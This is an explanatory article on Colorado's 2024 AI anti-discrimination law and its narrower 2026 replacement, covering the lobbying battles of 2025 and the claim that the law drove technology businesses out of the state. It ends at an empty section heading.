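# Why Colorado rewrote its AI law: industry lobbying and the argument that the law drove business away

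## Colorado's 2024 AI law and the law that replaced it

In May 2024 Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, a law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The state never put it into operation. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, a narrower law that replaces the first from 1 January 2027.

Two state senators who backed the replacement give different reasons for it. Robert Rodriguez, the Denver Democrat and Senate majority leader who sponsored both laws, told fellow lawmakers on 5 May 2026 that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending to influence AI policy (Woodruff, *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, 2026). Lisa Frizell, a Castle Rock Republican who was then assistant minority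 leader, told CBS News that the 2024 law would deter technology businesses from coming to Colorado and "actually ran some off" (*Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*).

### What the 2024 law required

Suppose a software company sells a program that scores rental applicants on their credit history, past addresses and court records, and a Denver property manager turns down a renter because of her low score. Both Colorado's 2024 AI law and its replacement call the software company the developer, the property manager the deployer, and the refusal a consequential decision. The 2024 law, *Senate Bill 24-205*, defined a consequential decision as one that significantly affects a person's access to housing, education, employment, lending, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or what the person pays for them.

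The 2024 law would still have applied if an employee had looked at the screening score of 41 and made the final decision herself. It covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that the system's output assisted the decision and could alter it, and a screening score meets both conditions.

The law targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability, religion, national origin, limited English or another protected trait. A program that marks applicants down for being born abroad is an example of differential treatment. Differential impact can occur even when a program has no information about birthplace. For example, a program that marks down anyone with a short American credit history may reject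 recent immigrants far more often than other applicants. Because only unlawful treatment or impact counted, a gap in refusal rates was not in itself a breach. The definition also excluded a company's own testing for bias and efforts to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity.

Developers and deployers each had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Reasonable care is a flexible legal standard, and a company cannot easily tell in advance whether it has met it, so the drafters tied it to a list of more concrete duties. If a company performed those duties, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

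The software company had to give the property manager a summary of the data behind the program, a description of the program's known and foreseeable limitations, an account of how it had tested for discrimination and what it had done about any it found, and instructions for using and monitoring the score. It also had to post a statement on its website describing the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If its testing showed that the program had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the company had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

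The property manager had more duties. It needed a written risk management programme that named the people and procedures it used to find and reduce discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. The manager also had to complete an impact assessment describing the score's purpose, the data used, the risks of discrimination, how well the score performed and who oversaw it. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification to the scoring software. It also had to check once a year that the score was not discriminating, and notify the attorney general within ninety days if it found that it was.

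A landlord with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the programme, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the system on its own data and met a few other conditions. It still owed applicants reasonable care and had to give them information.

Before deciding, the property manager had to tell the renter directly that it was using an AI system, what the system was for and how to contact the manager. After refusing her, it had to give the main reasons, how and how much the score had contributed, and the types and sources of data the program had used. It also had to let her correct any wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

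Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so individuals could not sue under it. A company had a defence if it found and fixed its own violation while following a recognised risk framework.

### The same refusal under the 2026 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps a reduced version of most of what the renter would notice, but drops most of the requirements she would not see. It contains no duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and does not require a risk management programme or an impact assessment. It also has no exemption for small deployers, who have little need of one because the duties that small landlords could skip under the 2024 law are gone.

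The new law replaces the term AI with automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations and similar outputs that people use in decisions about individuals. It applies where such an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The statute lists scoring as one way an output can do this, so the law covers the tenant-screening program. Consequential decisions still include those about residential leases and purchases, but no longer include those about legal services.

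Under the new law, the software developer must still provide documents describing the program's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations and how to carry out a human review. The documents no longer have to explain how the developer tested for discrimination or include limitations it should have foreseen but didn't know about. Under this wording, a developer that never compares its program's scores across racial groups has less to disclose than one that does.

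The property manager must still give notice before it uses the score, but a prominent public notice, such as a link near the online application form, can now replace individual notice to the renter. If it refuses her, it must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the score's role in it within thirty days. It must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to request the program's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data involved. The new law drops the 2024 requirement to state the principal reasons for the decision. The thirty-day duty also covers some offers, such as one with a deposit so much higher than other applicants pay that it effectively shuts her out.

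Suppose the renter learns from the explanation that her score of 41 rests on the eviction of someone with the same name. She can have the eviction record corrected, but she cannot demand a correction to the score itself, because the right covers inaccurate personal data and excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the refusal, must look at the relevant evidence that is available, and may not simply default to the program's output.

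That describes human review more fully than the 2024 law did, but the condition on it has changed. Under the 2024 law, review depended on whether it was technically feasible, which it nearly always would be for a rental application. Under the 2026 law, the property manager has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. A manager that handles thousands of applications a month might argue that reopening each refusal costs too much. Whether that argument would succeed depends on rules the attorney general has to write.

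If the renter believes that the score works against people of her race or origin, the 2026 law gives her no new claim, so she would rely on existing discrimination law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. In such a case, the 2026 law requires the court to divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the program as the developer intended or marketed it. Neither company can generally use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other.

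The attorney general is again the only enforcer and, until 2030, must usually give a company sixty days to correct a violation before suing. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in its summary, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, that individuals cannot sue violators and that many of the industries likeliest to use such technology are exempt. The 2024 law also barred private suits and had its own exemptions, including for insurers and banks already under comparable rules. The new exemption for hospitals and doctors is clearly wider. The one written for them in the 2024 law covered only AI-generated care recommendations that were not high-risk and that took effect only if a clinician acted on them, while the 2026 law excuses those operating in Colorado from most duties outside employment and financial assistance decisions.

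### From the first signature to the second

The Colorado Senate passed the 2024 law on 3 May, and the House passed it on 8 May. *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, by Forman, Glasser and Shah, recounts that Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May with a letter asking legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. The start date was 1 February 2026, which left the legislature the full 2025 regular session and the opening weeks of the 2026 session to make the changes.

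In that interval, the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group for the state's technology companies, campaigned to delay the law's start until at least 2027, Rocky Mountain Voice reported. Phil Weiser, the Democratic attorney general who would have had to enforce the law, called it "problematic" in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) and recommended a year's delay if legislators could not fix it in time. Amendments stalled in the 2025 session and again in a special session that Polis called that August, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), and Rodriguez proposed a postponement instead. The new start date was 30 June 2026.

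The Colorado Chamber of Commerce recommended that Polis convene a policy group on AI, and he did. The 2026 bill closely resembles the draft that the group released, according to Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to overturn the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice had joined the suit.

The bill moved quickly after it was introduced. The dates and votes below come from the Colorado General Assembly's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

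| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Introduction in the Senate |
| 7 May | Senate passes the bill, 34-1 |
| 9 May | House passes an amended version, 57-6 |
| 12 May | Senate accepts the House's changes and passes the bill again, 34-1 |
| 14 May | Polis signs |

Across the four committee votes, one member voted no. Some accounts give other dates. For example, Xikis writes in *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* that the Senate passed the bill on 14 May, but that was the day it was signed.

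Rodriguez carried the bill in the Senate with Senate President James Coleman. The other sponsors listed in the signed text include Frizell, Simpson and several more Republicans. Frizell's name does not appear on the 2024 law. But Rodriguez said of the new bill, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that," in Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor*.

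The 2026 law's repeal of the 2024 law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the rest of the 2026 law apart from some provisions, chiefly those on rule-making. The 2024 law's own start date was 30 June 2026, so, read literally, its duties applied for six months. In practice, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 law as "never implemented", and by August the attorney general's office, the only body that could have enforced it, was seeking comments on draft rules for its successor.

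A revised draft of 6 October keeps the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation, asked for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Weiser's office is to finish those rules while he prepares to become governor. Voters elected him in November 2026, and early in 2027 he succeeds Polis, who could not run again because of term limits, according to *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx* (Paul, 2026).

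## The case that industry money defeated the law

At the first hearing on the replacement bill that became the 2026 law, Rodriguez told the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee that the money spent on the topic could probably have built a new wing at the Capitol, "our own ballroom". Woodruff reported that he described the bill as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".

The headline on Woodruff's article says that money "doomed" the 2024 law. Rodriguez is quoted on how much companies spent, but Woodruff paraphrases him as saying that the law could not withstand the spending. In the quoted passages, Rodriguez names no company and gives no figure. As another reason for the narrower bill, he told the committee that the Trump administration had chosen "a different direction" on regulating AI.

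He had sounded more satisfied earlier in the spring. When the work group published its draft in March, he said that its members "kept the framework" and were trying to keep the important parts, according to Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026). Two days before the hearing, Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) quoted him saying the bill struck "an appropriate balance". A sponsor has reason both to praise a bill he wants to pass and to blame someone else for what it lacks, so his remarks are weak evidence. Better evidence for his explanation comes from 2025, when two of his own attempts to rewrite the law failed.

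### The amending bill of May 2025

Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25-318 on 28 April 2025, after about nine months of talks and nine days before the session ended. The bill offered business substantial concessions. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), it would have removed the duty of reasonable care, the central requirement of the 2024 law. It would also have narrowed the right to appeal, delayed the most expensive duties until 2027 and exempted companies with fewer than a hundred workers.

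Technology groups wanted more changes than the bill offered. TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained that the bill still didn't make clear when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision and gave companies only seven days to correct a violation, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. The Colorado Bankers Association feared that banks would have to notify a customer every time a fraud filter blocked a card payment.

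The hearing on SB25-318 took place on 5 May 2025. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce as opponents, while TechNet and the bankers asked for amendments. Rodriguez had planned to fall back on a short delay, to 14 April 2026. He asked Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, whether his bill was at least an improvement. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), she replied that if her board had thought so, the association would have sought amendments instead of opposing it. Rodriguez then moved to kill the bill, and the committee agreed, 5-2.

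Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, told the senators that industry had been given 90% of what it wanted. She said the bill failed because the technology companies could not agree on how the state should regulate them. David Stauss, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, also attributed the failure partly to a disagreement between developers and deployers over which of them should answer for a model's use. A divided industry can defeat a compromise however much it spends. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) pointed out that Rodriguez had also left little time to repair the bill by presenting his plan only at the end of the session.

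Industry money is a poor explanation for what happened next. Within hours after the bill died, Polis, Weiser, US Senator Michael Bennet, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver wrote to legislators asking them to delay the law until January 2027, as the technology association wanted. On the night of 6 May, Representative William Lindstedt, a Broomfield Democrat, tried to attach that delay to an unrelated bill about the attorney general's office. IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in that bill in the hours before the debate, according to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025).

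Representative Brianna Titone, the Arvada Democrat who had sponsored the 2024 law in the House, stopped them. The bill had to clear a preliminary vote by midnight, so she and Representative Yara Zokaie offered and discussed amendments until the deadline passed. The technology industry lost that night even though the governor and the attorney general were on its side.

Titone explained her opposition in The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). She said that if legislators kept giving companies more time, "they're going to try to repeal the law" because repeal would be so profitable.

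### The deal of August 2025

The special session that opened on 21 August 2025 was called mainly to close a budget gap, but Polis also put AI on the agenda. Rodriguez said he would rather have worked on the issue over the summer for a vote in January. He still introduced a new bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025).

This bill would itself have repealed the 2024 law. It did not require deployers to run risk management programmes or carry out yearly impact assessments. Developers would have had to describe the risks of their systems to deployers, and deployers would have had to tell people when a system influenced a decision about them and what personal information it used. The bill also made developers and deployers "jointly and severally" liable when the use of a system led to a violation of the law. So by August 2025 the legislator who wrote the 2024 law was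 prepared to give up much of it if the companies building these systems shared liability for harm the systems caused.

Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the full award from any one party at fault. Suppose the renter with the score of 41 wins $60,000 in a discrimination case, and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the property manager and 30% on the software company. She could collect all $60,000 from the software company, which would then have to seek $42,000 from the manager, who might not be able to pay. If each company owed only its own share, the software company would pay $18,000.

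Consumer, disability and labour groups testified for the bill on the first day. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, opposed it, and TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. An association of school executives, the Governor's Office of Information Technology and the state's economic development office also asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025).

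Some Democrats had doubts too. To get the bill through the Senate Appropriations Committee, Rodriguez gave his party an extra seat and replaced a Democrat who appeared to oppose it, a step that The Colorado Sun called highly unusual. The committee still approved the bill by only 4-3, because Judy Amabile, a Boulder Democrat, voted no. She worried that the legislature was rushing and complained that "every single little fiefdom" of interest groups was fighting the others.

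On the evening of Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told their colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. It would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability, according to Wilson's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*. The deal was collapsing by Monday morning, and that day Rodriguez rewrote his bill to delay the law. The version the Senate passed changes only the start date of the 2024 law's duties, to 30 June 2026. The House approved the delay 48-14 and the Senate 29-3.

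### Who walked away, and from which clause

The bill had included both joint liability and an exception for developers from the start. To qualify for the exception, a developer had to prove that the deployer had misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had expressly forbidden it.

On Sunday Rodriguez offered an amendment that deleted this defence. Under the replacement, printed in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), a developer would share liability only if the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose, had used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate, and had not materially altered the output with its own data and judgement. A jury would set each company's percentage of fault, and a company held liable could seek a contribution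 from the other.

The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that this amendment drew the flood of complaints because it removed the "safe harbor" for developers. The second version was not obviously harsher than the first, since it removed that defence but also limited the cases in which a developer would need one. Rodriguez withdrew the amendment the same day, and all 35 senators voted with him. Simon, in *Colorado’s AI Act*, describes this as an attempt, made too late, to save the compromise.

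Rodriguez told the Senate on Monday that his coalition had reached a deal less than 24 hours earlier and that technology companies had undone it overnight, according to *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor* (Brumer and Wilson, 2025). He said consumer groups, educators, labour and business had all come together, but "big tech" disliked the liability.

It is less clear whether the largest companies ever joined the deal. On Sunday night the terms affecting them were still open, their representatives complained that the negotiators had cut them out, and Rodriguez told reporters, "There's no deal yet." The Colorado Sun describes the tentative agreement as one among consumer advocates, "some in the tech industry" and others. None of these accounts names a company that accepted the terms and then backed out. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software makers,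 said that the proposed deal "fell short". Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reported that the Colorado Chamber called the liability provision "harmful" and urged legislators to vote against it. The business support Rodriguez claimed therefore did not extend to the state's main business federation.

Other Democrats shared his view of the companies. Julie Gonzales, a Denver senator, voted for the delay but told the chamber that all 35 of its members had witnessed "the stunning brunt of AI leverage". Titone took her name off the bill in protest and urged the House to reject it. The Colorado Sun quoted her as saying that the big companies "do not want compromise, they do not want any liability". She also accused them of wanting too much influence over the drafting. Both women took part in the session and could see the pressure firsthand, but Titone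 had sponsored the failed compromise, and neither said which votes the pressure had changed.

### From spending to a narrower law

For Rodriguez's explanation to be right, companies must have paid lobbyists who gained access to the negotiations and could credibly threaten to sink a bill or move jobs elsewhere. Their opposition must then have blocked one compromise after another, until the law's start date was so close that its sponsor accepted whatever could pass.

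Lobbyists had access. Bzdek, in *The big winner of the special session?*, cites a count of about 150 lobbyists working on the August bill, in a legislature of 100 members. But access did not get the largest companies a settlement they liked on the Sunday night, when they were the ones complaining of being excluded. They could, however, stop a settlement they disliked. The Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026) says that "a howling lobby" scuttled the August deal within half a day, which is the best single piece of evidence for Rodriguez's case.

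The same article reports that in 2026 Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and sponsor of the new bill, tried in private to restore impact assessments, a central part of his original law. His proposal would have given some protection to companies that completed them. He dropped the idea because it risked breaking the truce that the work group had reached. He said the assessments had been the main issue for venture capitalists and start-ups, which would find them harder to carry out than large AI companies would. This suggests that industry had an effective veto, though not necessarily that the companies with the most to spend held it. The truce also bound groups on the other side. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a member of the work group, warned senators that changes could upset a compromise in which everyone had given something up.

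The last step, in which the deadline forces the sponsor to settle, is the hardest to explain with industry money. If legislators passed nothing, the 2024 law would take effect as written. In theory, that gave Rodriguez the stronger position, because he had written the law and the companies feared it. He could have refused every weaker bill and waited.

He had several reasons not to let the deadline pass. After the 2025 session he said the plan had always been to adjust the policy, which no other state had tried. *5 takeaways from Colorados 2025 special session* (Goodland, 2025) reports that schools and colleges would also have had to comply and worried about the cost. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the law. Bzdek, who thinks the technology industry was the session's biggest winner, attributes much of the industry's influence to the governor, a former technology entrepreneur.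 In April 2026 Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement because of xAI's lawsuit, so letting the deadline pass would no longer have put the law into practice. Lobbying may have strengthened some of these pressures, but it did not create all of them.

Observers of the August session disagreed about who had won. Simon called the outcome a defeat for the lobbyists, because every duty in the 2024 law survived and the new start date was only two months later than the one Rodriguez had already offered. Oduro (2025), in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, argued that the delay gave companies another session in which to weaken the law or have it repealed. The legislature replaced the law within nine months, which confirmed her argument and Titone's warning from May. The replacement depended on the delay, because the law would otherwise have started in February 2026, before the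 legislature had time to replace it.

### The industry's reply

Business groups gave a different account of the delay. Saunders said the extra months would allow "practical solutions that strengthen consumer trust, safeguard jobs and preserve Colorado's competitiveness". Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, thanked Rodriguez for giving companies more time instead of "pushing bad policy through a rushed special-session process".

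The August bill originally required deployers to list the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced a system's output. *AI regulation, taxes* (Colorado Politics, 2025) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, told Rodriguez that this might be technically impossible and that small businesses could not afford to comply. Rodriguez removed the requirement on the Sunday, which suggests that the objection had some merit, or at least that he was willing to trade the requirement away.

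Goodland's analysis supports the complaint about haste. Legislators introduced four competing AI bills in a six-day session without a prior agreement. By contrast, the governor, legislators and two key groups had settled their differences before a 2024 special session on property taxes, which went smoothly.

The next year's events also fit the industry's account. The work group negotiated for months, and on 5 May 2026 the Colorado Technology Association, which had opposed the amending bill a year earlier, testified in favour of its successor. No witness asked the committee to reject it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). The previous August, the companies had rejected a clause that could have made a developer pay a deployer's share of the liability as well as its own. But the association supported the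 new bill even though it held developers responsible for their own share of the fault in discrimination cases, so Titone's charge that the companies wanted no liability at all is too strong.

But the association's support also fits Rodriguez's explanation, if the companies held out for a weaker law and got one. The bill they endorsed had neither joint liability nor the impact assessments he wanted to restore. To show that they had objected to bad drafting and not to regulation itself, business groups also argued that Colorado would have been the only state with such a liability rule and that AI developers would have moved their work elsewhere.

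## The case that the law was driving business away

In May 2026, with the replacement bill on Polis's desk, Frizell told CBS News that the 2024 law "would have a chilling effect" on attracting technology businesses. She added that it "actually ran some off, because it messages that Colorado is not open for business". CBS identified her as Senate minority leader, but Cleave Simpson held that post.

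Frizell claimed that the law discouraged some companies from coming to Colorado and drove others out. A company that was discouraged may never have told anyone it considered the state, but companies that left had offices there, so somebody should be able to name them. The CBS report names none. Others who make the argument usually point to Palantir, the defence software company that announced in February 2026 that it was moving its headquarters from Denver to Florida. Frizell was also speaking in support of the replacement, which gave her a reason to stress the harm done by the law it replaced.

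Leading Democrats had been repeating a milder version of the argument for two years. Some 200 business leaders wrote to Polis about their concerns soon after he signed the 2024 law, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024). That June, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez published a letter that promised revisions and passed on warnings from Colorado companies about "prohibitively high costs", job losses and "a diminished capacity to raise capital". Rodriguez, who would later blame industry money, was therefore repeating the economic argument within weeks of the law's signing.

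Polis, Weiser and three members of Congress urged legislators to postpone the law and asked for a framework that would protect consumers without "driving business away from our state" (quoted in Complete Colorado's *Colorado legislature takes up rewrite of poorly crafted AI law*). Weiser repeated the warning at a conference in August 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). In the June 2024 letter, at least, the signatories were relaying what companies had told them, so the letter shows that the warnings had persuaded people outside the industry but is not independent evidence that the warnings were right.

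### How a law not yet in force could move investment

Companies open offices expecting to use them for years, so a rule due to start in 2026 can affect a decision made in 2024. Few companies seem to have spent much on compliance that early. Amy de La Lama, a technology lawyer in Boulder, told The Colorado Sun in spring 2025 that she was not seeing clients rush to prepare for the AI law as they had for earlier privacy laws. Any effect on business decisions before the start date would therefore have come mainly from what founders and investors expected the law to do.

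Some expected the law to be expensive to comply with. Jeremy Becker co-founded Cloverleaf AI, a Denver company whose software transcribes local government meetings and searches them for business opportunities. He wrote in an opinion column for The Colorado Sun that European Union requirements similar to Colorado's typically cost start-ups like his "tens of thousands of dollars".

His company is an odd example because its software finds towns that need cheaper waste disposal, while most of the 2024 law's duties applied only to systems used in decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. Becker may have misread the law, or he may have worried about what a client would do with his reports. He asked legislators to clarify what counted as "high-risk". A founder who wrongly believes that a law covers his company may still plan around it, so such mistakes could have reduced investment in Colorado.

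Jon Nordmark worried about having to explain rejections to job applicants. His Denver company, Iterate.ai, employed about 100 people, too many for the small-deployer exemption, and had only recently hired its first human resources manager. It had four job openings and more than 4,600 active applications, some from LinkedIn, which uses AI to match candidates with jobs. Nordmark told the Sun that if some 2,000 applicants asked why the company had turned them down, answering would be "a massive resource burden". Replies that took fifteen minutes each would add up to 500 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's working year.

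Nordmark may have underestimated the work. Under the 2024 law, an employer that relied on a covered system owed reasons to everyone it rejected with the system's help, whether or not they asked. But lawyers who discussed his example with the Sun expected the job-matching service to handle the appeals. Margot Kaminski, a University of Colorado law professor who served with Nordmark on the state's AI task force, said the law was "not actually that onerous as far as legal obligations go".

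Companies can budget for paperwork more easily than for unpredictable liability. Eli Wood, founder of the software company Black Flag Design, relied on open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. He warned in 2024 that the law could penalise a small business for bias that came from the open-source system rather than its own work. He wanted legislators to regulate large corporations' models instead.

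Suppose the company that sold the tenant-screening program had five employees and had built the program on someone else's free model. It might be unable to find out why the model marked down certain renters, yet it would still owe those renters reasonable care. That duty did not cover every hidden flaw, but the company could not know in advance which ones a court would consider foreseeable.

Investors in small companies had a similar complaint. Chris Erickson co-founded Range Ventures, a venture capital firm that backed MagicSchool AI. The start-up builds tools for teachers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Erickson told the Sun that he did not think guardrails were "a terrible place to be". He thought the two sides would have agreed sooner if the law had started with developers and made sure they measured how their systems behaved.

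Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, because a company needs much the same documents whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. If preparing them costs $40,000, a start-up with $1 million in revenue spends 4% of its revenue on them, while a company with $1 billion spends 0.004%. The 2024 law's exemption for organisations with fewer than fifty employees helped small deployers but not small developers, so a five-person company selling hiring software would have had the same developer duties as a large one.

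In his May 2025 testimony, Weiser proposed exempting young start-ups from impact assessments, including those that were no more than five years old, had raised up to $10 million and had earned up to $5 million in revenue. Forseth, the AFL-CIO lobbyist, objected to the law's existing exemption. She thought letting smaller companies discriminate because they had fewer employees would make the law almost obsolete.

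These costs explain why a founder would dislike the 2024 law, but not why she would move. The law covered companies doing business in Colorado wherever they had their headquarters. The tenant-screening company would have had the same duties if it had moved to Texas and kept selling to Denver landlords. In TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), NetChoice and more than a dozen other groups that opposed the law warned that entrepreneurs outside Colorado would also face pressure to comply. Moving jobs out of the state would have helped a company like Nordmark's as an employer, because it would have had fewer Colorado applicants to answer. But the law would still have applied to its products unless it gave up its Colorado customers.

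The argument that the law drove companies out therefore depends heavily on what they thought Colorado would do next. Ruthie Barko, TechNet's Colorado director, told senators in May 2025 that six other states had stalled similar bills since Polis signed the law and that Virginia's governor had vetoed one. She said that being the only state with such a law would put Colorado "at a severe disadvantage", The Sum & Substance reported. An investor comparing Colorado with Utah might not read either state's AI rules, but might notice that Colorado had passed a law no other state had adopted and expect more like it.

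Consultants who help companies choose sites may react the same way, since they start with many places and need reasons to drop some. The Denver Gazette (2026) quoted a report warning that a well-known company's exit may also hurt a state's reputation, particularly when the company blames state policy.

Uncertainty about the rules could also put companies off. In *Colorado’s AI Law Won’t Work*, an opinion piece republished by the Boulder Chamber, Singer (2025) wrote that some companies in health care, education and clean energy were already choosing not to relocate to Colorado or were planning to leave. He argued that "they can't survive the ambiguity", though they did not fear regulation. Like Frizell, who made a similar claim nine months later, Singer named no companies. The delays that business groups asked for spared companies the expense of complying. But if Singer was right about ambiguity,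 the delays also did harm, because they prolonged the period in which nobody knew what the final rules would be.

### Who said they might leave

By spring 2026 the complaint had reached the national press. The Wall Street Journal's *Entrepreneurs Flocked to Colorado. Now Red Tape Is Driving Some Away* (2026) reported that more than 300 business leaders blamed burdensome regulation for slowing growth and driving out dozens of companies.

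Blake Scholl, the chief executive of the Denver jet maker Boom Supersonic, made the most direct threat. He told the Journal that Texas and North Carolina would love to have his company and that "We might leave." He also said that "AI is moving fast", and PYMNTS's summary of the Journal article, *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026), places his remarks in a discussion of the AI law and other regulation. But Boom is adapting its jet engine to generate power for data centres, and The Denver Gazette's *Supersonic jet maker says engines can power data centers* attributes the possible move to Colorado's and Denver's data-centre rules. Those rules are separate from the AI law's requirements, such as whether a landlord must explain a rejected application.

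PYMNTS quoted two venture capitalists who were less dramatic. Seth Levine compared Colorado's political evolution to California's, a complaint about much more than AI. Adam Burrows, Erickson's co-founder at Range Ventures, called the 2026 bill "a massive improvement" on the 2024 law. Polis denied that there was a general decline and told the Journal that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving. He added that Colorado still had 21 unicorns, private start-ups worth at least $1 billion.

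Kyle Shannon, who leads a Denver group of AI enthusiasts called AI Salon and founded a company that makes a video storytelling app, had testified against the 2024 law. In a June column for The Colorado Sun (2026), he went further than most and wrote that the law's passage had helped start a technology exodus. He cited a report by the Colorado Chamber Foundation as evidence and gave no examples from his own experience or from founders he knew. Becker had written only that some AI businesses "may be forced to close or leave". Neither man said his own company was leaving.

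### The letter that Polis sent to himself

The largest public statement of the business-climate argument was an open letter, *Ensuring Colorado's Innovation Future*, released in April 2026. Dan Caruso, a Boulder investor who founded the bandwidth company Zayo, organised it and found 233 cosigners, according to The Gazette's *State business leaders, Polis send warning as companies leave*. The cosigners included technology founders, investors, property developers and Furman, the Colorado Chamber's president.

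The signatories wrote that people deciding where to invest increasingly saw Colorado as "less predictable and less competitive" than other states. They cited Palantir's departure and private conversations with founders, chief executives and investors. Their nine requests included a 20-year technology strategy, an assessment of why businesses were choosing other states, less hostile political rhetoric and faster permitting to increase the housing supply.

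The letter mentions neither the 2024 law nor taxes. It discusses AI only as a technology that is changing the economy and that Colorado should not miss out on. Axios' *Colorado leaders warn of a "deteriorating" business climate* reported that the signatories were concerned "specifically" about pending AI restrictions and about labour and environmental rules, but the letter contains only a general request for officials to remove policy barriers. The 233 signatures are good evidence that business leaders were worried about Colorado but weak evidence that the AI law was the reason, since a property developer, for example, could have signed because of building permits alone.

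Caruso himself blamed the AI law, telling The Gazette that it was "the most glaring" of the recent decisions that had sent companies and investors the wrong message. He said it was "silly to single ourselves out" and had urged legislators to repeal the law and start again. He hoped the letter would give them an opportunity to do so.

He also compiled a 77-page assessment of Colorado's appeal to technology companies, which found the state getting worse on 11 of 12 factors, according to Bzdek's *Band of tech entrepreneurs sounds alarm on Colorado’s business climate*. The AI law appears there in a long list of burdens, along with limits on greenhouse-gas emissions and a paid family leave programme that voters approved in 2020. Although Caruso singled out the AI law more clearly than other critics did, he saw it as only part of the problem. After the legislature replaced it, he called the vote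 a meaningful correction but "not yet the full reset" that the state's reputation needed.

Polis signed the letter and was also one of the people it was addressed to. Caruso said the governor had contacted him and offered to sign it and help present it. Sengenberger (2026), in *Polis is anti-business. Just ask Polis*, mocked Polis for taking both sides and pointed out that he had signed the AI law along with many of the other laws and fees businesses disliked.

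Polis's signature on the letter adds little to the case against the AI law in particular. He was already a critic of the law, and when he presented the letter he told a television interviewer that the issue was not one bill. "The lack of predictability is absolutely a problem," he said, and he counted the risk that voters would pass new ballot measures as part of that problem.

### The trade groups and their critics

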